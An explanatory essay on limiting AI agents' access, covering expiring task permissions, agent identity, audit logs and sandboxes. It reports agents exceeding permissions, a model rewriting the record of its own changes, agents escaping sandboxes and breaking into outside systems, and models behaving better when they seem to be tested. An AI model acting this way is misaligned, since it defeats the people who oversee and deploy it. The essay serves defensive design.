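Most companies grant access by role. An estimator can open the bid folder, the client list and the shared mailbox because estimators need them, and she keeps that access until she changes jobs. This works fairly well for people because their jobs are much the same from month to month, they use only part of their access on any day, and they would find it odd to open a folder just because they can.

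An agent may answer a supplier in the morning and correct a spreadsheet in the afternoon. A role that covers both jobs gives the agent more access than either one needs. If something misleads the agent while it is answering the supplier, it can misuse its access to the spreadsheet. A very narrow role often gives too little access, because many tasks turn out to need something that nobody expected.

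One answer is to grant permission when a task needs it and withdraw it afterwards. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, tested this on coding agents with a program called PORTICO, which sits between the model and its tools. Somebody first writes a contract for the task. It lists what the agent gets at the start, what it may ask for later, what ends each temporary permission and what it can never have. In one example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to a program, which means changing a second file as well as the main one:

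1. The agent starts with the main file, one test file and the command that runs the test.
2. It tries to read some notes on packaging. The contract forbids this, so PORTICO refuses.
3. It asks for the second file. The contract allows this on request, so PORTICO issues temporary keys for reading and changing that file.
4. The agent makes the change. PORTICO runs the tests, they pass, and the keys expire.
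5. If the agent tries an old key, PORTICO refuses before anything happens.

The agent can't keep or reopen a permission by writing that it still needs the file. That requires an event the model doesn't control, such as a test that PORTICO ran itself or a decision by an authenticated person.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs of one test. When the agent later tried to reread a file it no longer needed, PORTICO refused every time and the other version always allowed it. In six further cases, an agent was told to reuse a permission that had ended to change a file, alter the project's version history or contact an outside address. All six attempts failed with PORTICO and succeeded with the other version.

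These results mainly confirm that the program works as designed. The other version had no way to withdraw a permission, so it was bound to fail. The same is true of the main safety result. In 17 scenarios with tempting but forbidden resources, agents with a fixed allowlist broke the rules in 82% of runs, compared with none under PORTICO. But the contract that PORTICO enforced also determined what counted as breaking the rules, so the test would not have caught a mistake in the contract.

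The cost in finished work is more informative:

| Access | Completed, out of 185 runs |
|---|---|
| Fixed allowlist | 180 (97%) |
| PORTICO with temporary permissions | 161 (87%) |
| Initial permissions only | About 39 (21%) |

Temporary permissions let agents do most of the work that a narrow starting set had blocked, but about one run in ten still failed when it would have succeeded with standing access. In separate tests on real software projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, while the version that never withdrew permissions completed all 42. The failures included contracts that ended a permission too early and agents that didn't ask for a new one.

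A company would also have to write the contracts, and Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long that takes or whether two people would write the same contract for the same job. Writing one is easiest to justify for a recurring job, since it could cover many runs. But recurring jobs also make it harder to require approval for each use of access. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an agent that updates a user's calendar from their inbox every day needs the same access each time, and loses much of its value if the user has to grant that access every morning.

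Withdrawing a permission doesn't erase what the agent has already read. If the agent read a file containing a password, the password stays in the conversation after the agent's access to the file expires. Expiry therefore protects better against later changes than against leaks, and it works best when the secret never reaches the model.

### Whose authority is the agent using?

Access rules also depend on identifying who is making a request. Giving each agent a separate, limited credential, as Cowork does, keeps the agent's actions separate from the user's. Anthropic leaves open the harder question of whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user and inherit her permissions, though it expects the answer to be a mixture of the two.

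An agent that inherits the estimator's permissions can do anything she can, including things she would never ask for. But an agent with its own fixed permissions might do something for a junior employee that he isn't allowed to do himself, which is the confused deputy problem again.

The Coalition for Secure AI would have every action authorized by a rule that specifies the principal (the person or system on whose behalf the agent acts), the action, the resource and the conditions. It contrasts this with the agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation. That agent had permission to use the cancellation function, but the permission wasn't limited to its own user's bookings. A rule with all four parts would have let it cancel only its own user's reservations.

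The Coalition also wants an agent that delegates to another to pass on only part of its own authority. The estimator might be able to open every project, but she gives her assistant access to just one client's project, and the assistant lets a helper read a single drawing. If an attacker then takes over the helper with a planted instruction, the attacker can read only that drawing.

Microsoft adds that agents in high-risk systems should prove their identity cryptographically. A coordinating agent shouldn't grant extra permissions just because a message is labeled as coming from the finance agent. Cryptographic proof stops impostors, but the real finance agent can still sign a harmful request after being misled by a malicious invoice, so designers also need to narrow agents' authority.

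### Written policies and audit logs

For a model, a written policy is only text in the prompt. Such policies helped in Anthropic's weakened sandboxes, but they didn't reliably stop agents whose task had no permitted solution.

A policy is therefore worth writing, especially one that tells the agent what to do when it gets stuck, but a company can't rely on it to stop the agent. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed* (2026) says that in the summer's incidents, the instructions described one set of boundaries while the technology enforced another. A company can look for such gaps by asking, for each rule in its policy, what would happen if the agent ignored it. If nothing would stop the agent from breaking a serious rule, that rule needs a technical control.

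Audit logs rely on wrongdoing looking unusual and on the name in the log identifying whoever made the decision. But an agent's theft can look like a routine, authorised call. A more useful log would record the user, the agent, the exact values in each call and the permission that allowed it. PORTICO comes close to this by recording the task, the requested action, its target, the permission, the decision and the reason. The log also has to be stored where the agent can't change it, because in AISI's test Claude Mythos 5 rewrote the record of its own changes.

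A good log is useful only if somebody acts on it. Green (2026) recounts in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that a team at OpenAI saw an agent posting to an unauthorised message board in late May and did nothing. OpenAI acted only in early July, when the agents' traffic crashed the server they were using. A company should decide beforehand who may stop an agent and which events require them to do so.

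### Are isolation and least privilege enough?

After the 2026 incidents, most security practitioners blamed the companies for neglecting basic precautions, according to AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026). Many AI safety researchers instead saw a crisis in alignment, the effort to make models pursue what their developers intend. They expect the problem to get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning.

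A good deal of evidence supports the security practitioners. Somebody had mistakenly left a connection open in Anthropic's own tests, and InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports that a similar error let Meta's Muse Spark break into another company. Both were common configuration errors with standard fixes. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* (2026) argues that the profession has long applied least privilege, network segmentation and layered defences to people and software, and now has to extend them to agents. Anthropic similarly says that the agents in its products still read files, open connections and start programs, and that the mature tools for limiting these actions held up.

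One objection to relying on existing containment tools is that they earned their reputation against less capable attackers. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, cites a test by the security firm Trail of Bits in which GPT-5.6-Cyber broke out of virtual machines. The tester had expected it to succeed, but the frequency and manner of its escapes "removed all doubt". He concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain an agent that is good at hacking, because the machine has too many parts to attack, including seemingly harmless ones such as the display. If a model can find previously unknown flaws, a company can't be sure that any software boundary will hold against it, so it also matters whether the model will try to cross one.

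Green's account of the OpenAI incident gives some support to both sides. The agents could reach the outside only through a server that supplied software packages, and they got past it using a chain of previously unknown flaws. They used two more to get into Hugging Face. A least-privilege policy would not have revealed any of those flaws. But OpenAI had more than a month's warning. When it rebuilt the crashed server, it did not patch an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks, and by 19 July the agents had administrator access to a research cluster.

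After a new kind of failure broke the first boundary, an old one made the damage worse. This fits AI as Normal Technology, which holds that known methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but that controlling agents is still an unsolved problem. It calls for more research, work to turn existing research into usable tools, and changes in how companies are run so that staff use those tools.

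Some classical controls also weaken faster than others as models improve. A better model may find a way out of a sandbox, but it can't leak a password that was never on the machine. A company that doubts its sandbox can therefore limit what an escaped agent would find by running the agent on a separate machine with nothing valuable on it or nearby. An open letter with 499 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposes stricter controls for models that can find and exploit software flaws. According to InfoCom, it calls for developers and testers to disconnect such models from the internet by default, for an international body to set containment standards, and for companies to record and publish failures.

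An agent whose job is to send email or book appointments can't do that job while disconnected. In *Forget the sandbox*, Sabin (2026) reports that the security industry is looking for ways to control agents without making them useless. She quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who wants systems whose behaviour people can observe and whose limits they can test.

The best argument for counting a model's restraint as a safeguard is that nobody can write a rule for every misuse of legitimate access, even in a system with no unknown flaws. The gym agent used a function it was allowed to use, without breaking through any boundary, but in a way its user wouldn't have wanted. Tighter authorisation would have stopped that case. Companies rely on employees' judgement in cases the rules don't cover, and they will have to rely on models' judgement too.

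They have less reason to trust it, though, because a model may behave better when a situation looks like a test, and a new version may behave differently from the last. The open letter calls for more research to make models predictable, and for stronger isolation in the meantime. That seems right, as long as no company relaxes a boundary because its newest model did well in a test of restraint.

The dispute between the two camps makes little practical difference to an ordinary firm. The building firm's assistant is unlikely to use unknown flaws to attack its virtual machine. It is much more likely to send the wrong file to the wrong person, using permissions it should never have had. The dispute matters most to companies that build or test models for hacking, which should plan for the sandbox to fail.

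| Control | What it assumes about people | Verdict | Version for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Almost nothing | Keep | Grant access for the task, not for the job |
| Sandboxes and network limits | Attackers have limited skill and patience | Keep | Test the configuration, keep secrets outside, and disconnect models that can find new flaws |
| Checking payments against details on file | A convincing request can fool anyone | Keep | Software compares the account with a verified list |
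| Approval of serious actions | The reviewer is attentive and sees the real action | Redesign | Fixed rules decide when to ask, and software describes the actual call |
| Access by role | The job changes slowly | Redesign | Permissions that expire, with a trusted way to renew them |
| Personal logins | One account means one decision-maker | Redesign | A separate identity for each agent, with authority that narrows at each handover |
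| A second reviewer | Colleagues make different mistakes | Redesign | A test, or a model whose errors overlap less |
| Audit logs | Wrongdoing looks unusual | Redesign | Full details of each call, stored out of the agent's reach, and somebody with the duty to act |
| Approval of every step | Attention doesn't run out | Do not rely on | Use a sandbox, so that most steps need no approval |
| Written policy as a barrier | Readers fear the consequences and share unstated rules | Do not rely on | Keep the policy as guidance, and back serious rules with technical limits |
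| Threat of punishment | The offender has something to lose | Do not rely on | Aim sanctions at the people who deploy or misuse the agent |
| Good judgement alone | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Do not rely on | Train and test for restraint, inside limits that hold without it |
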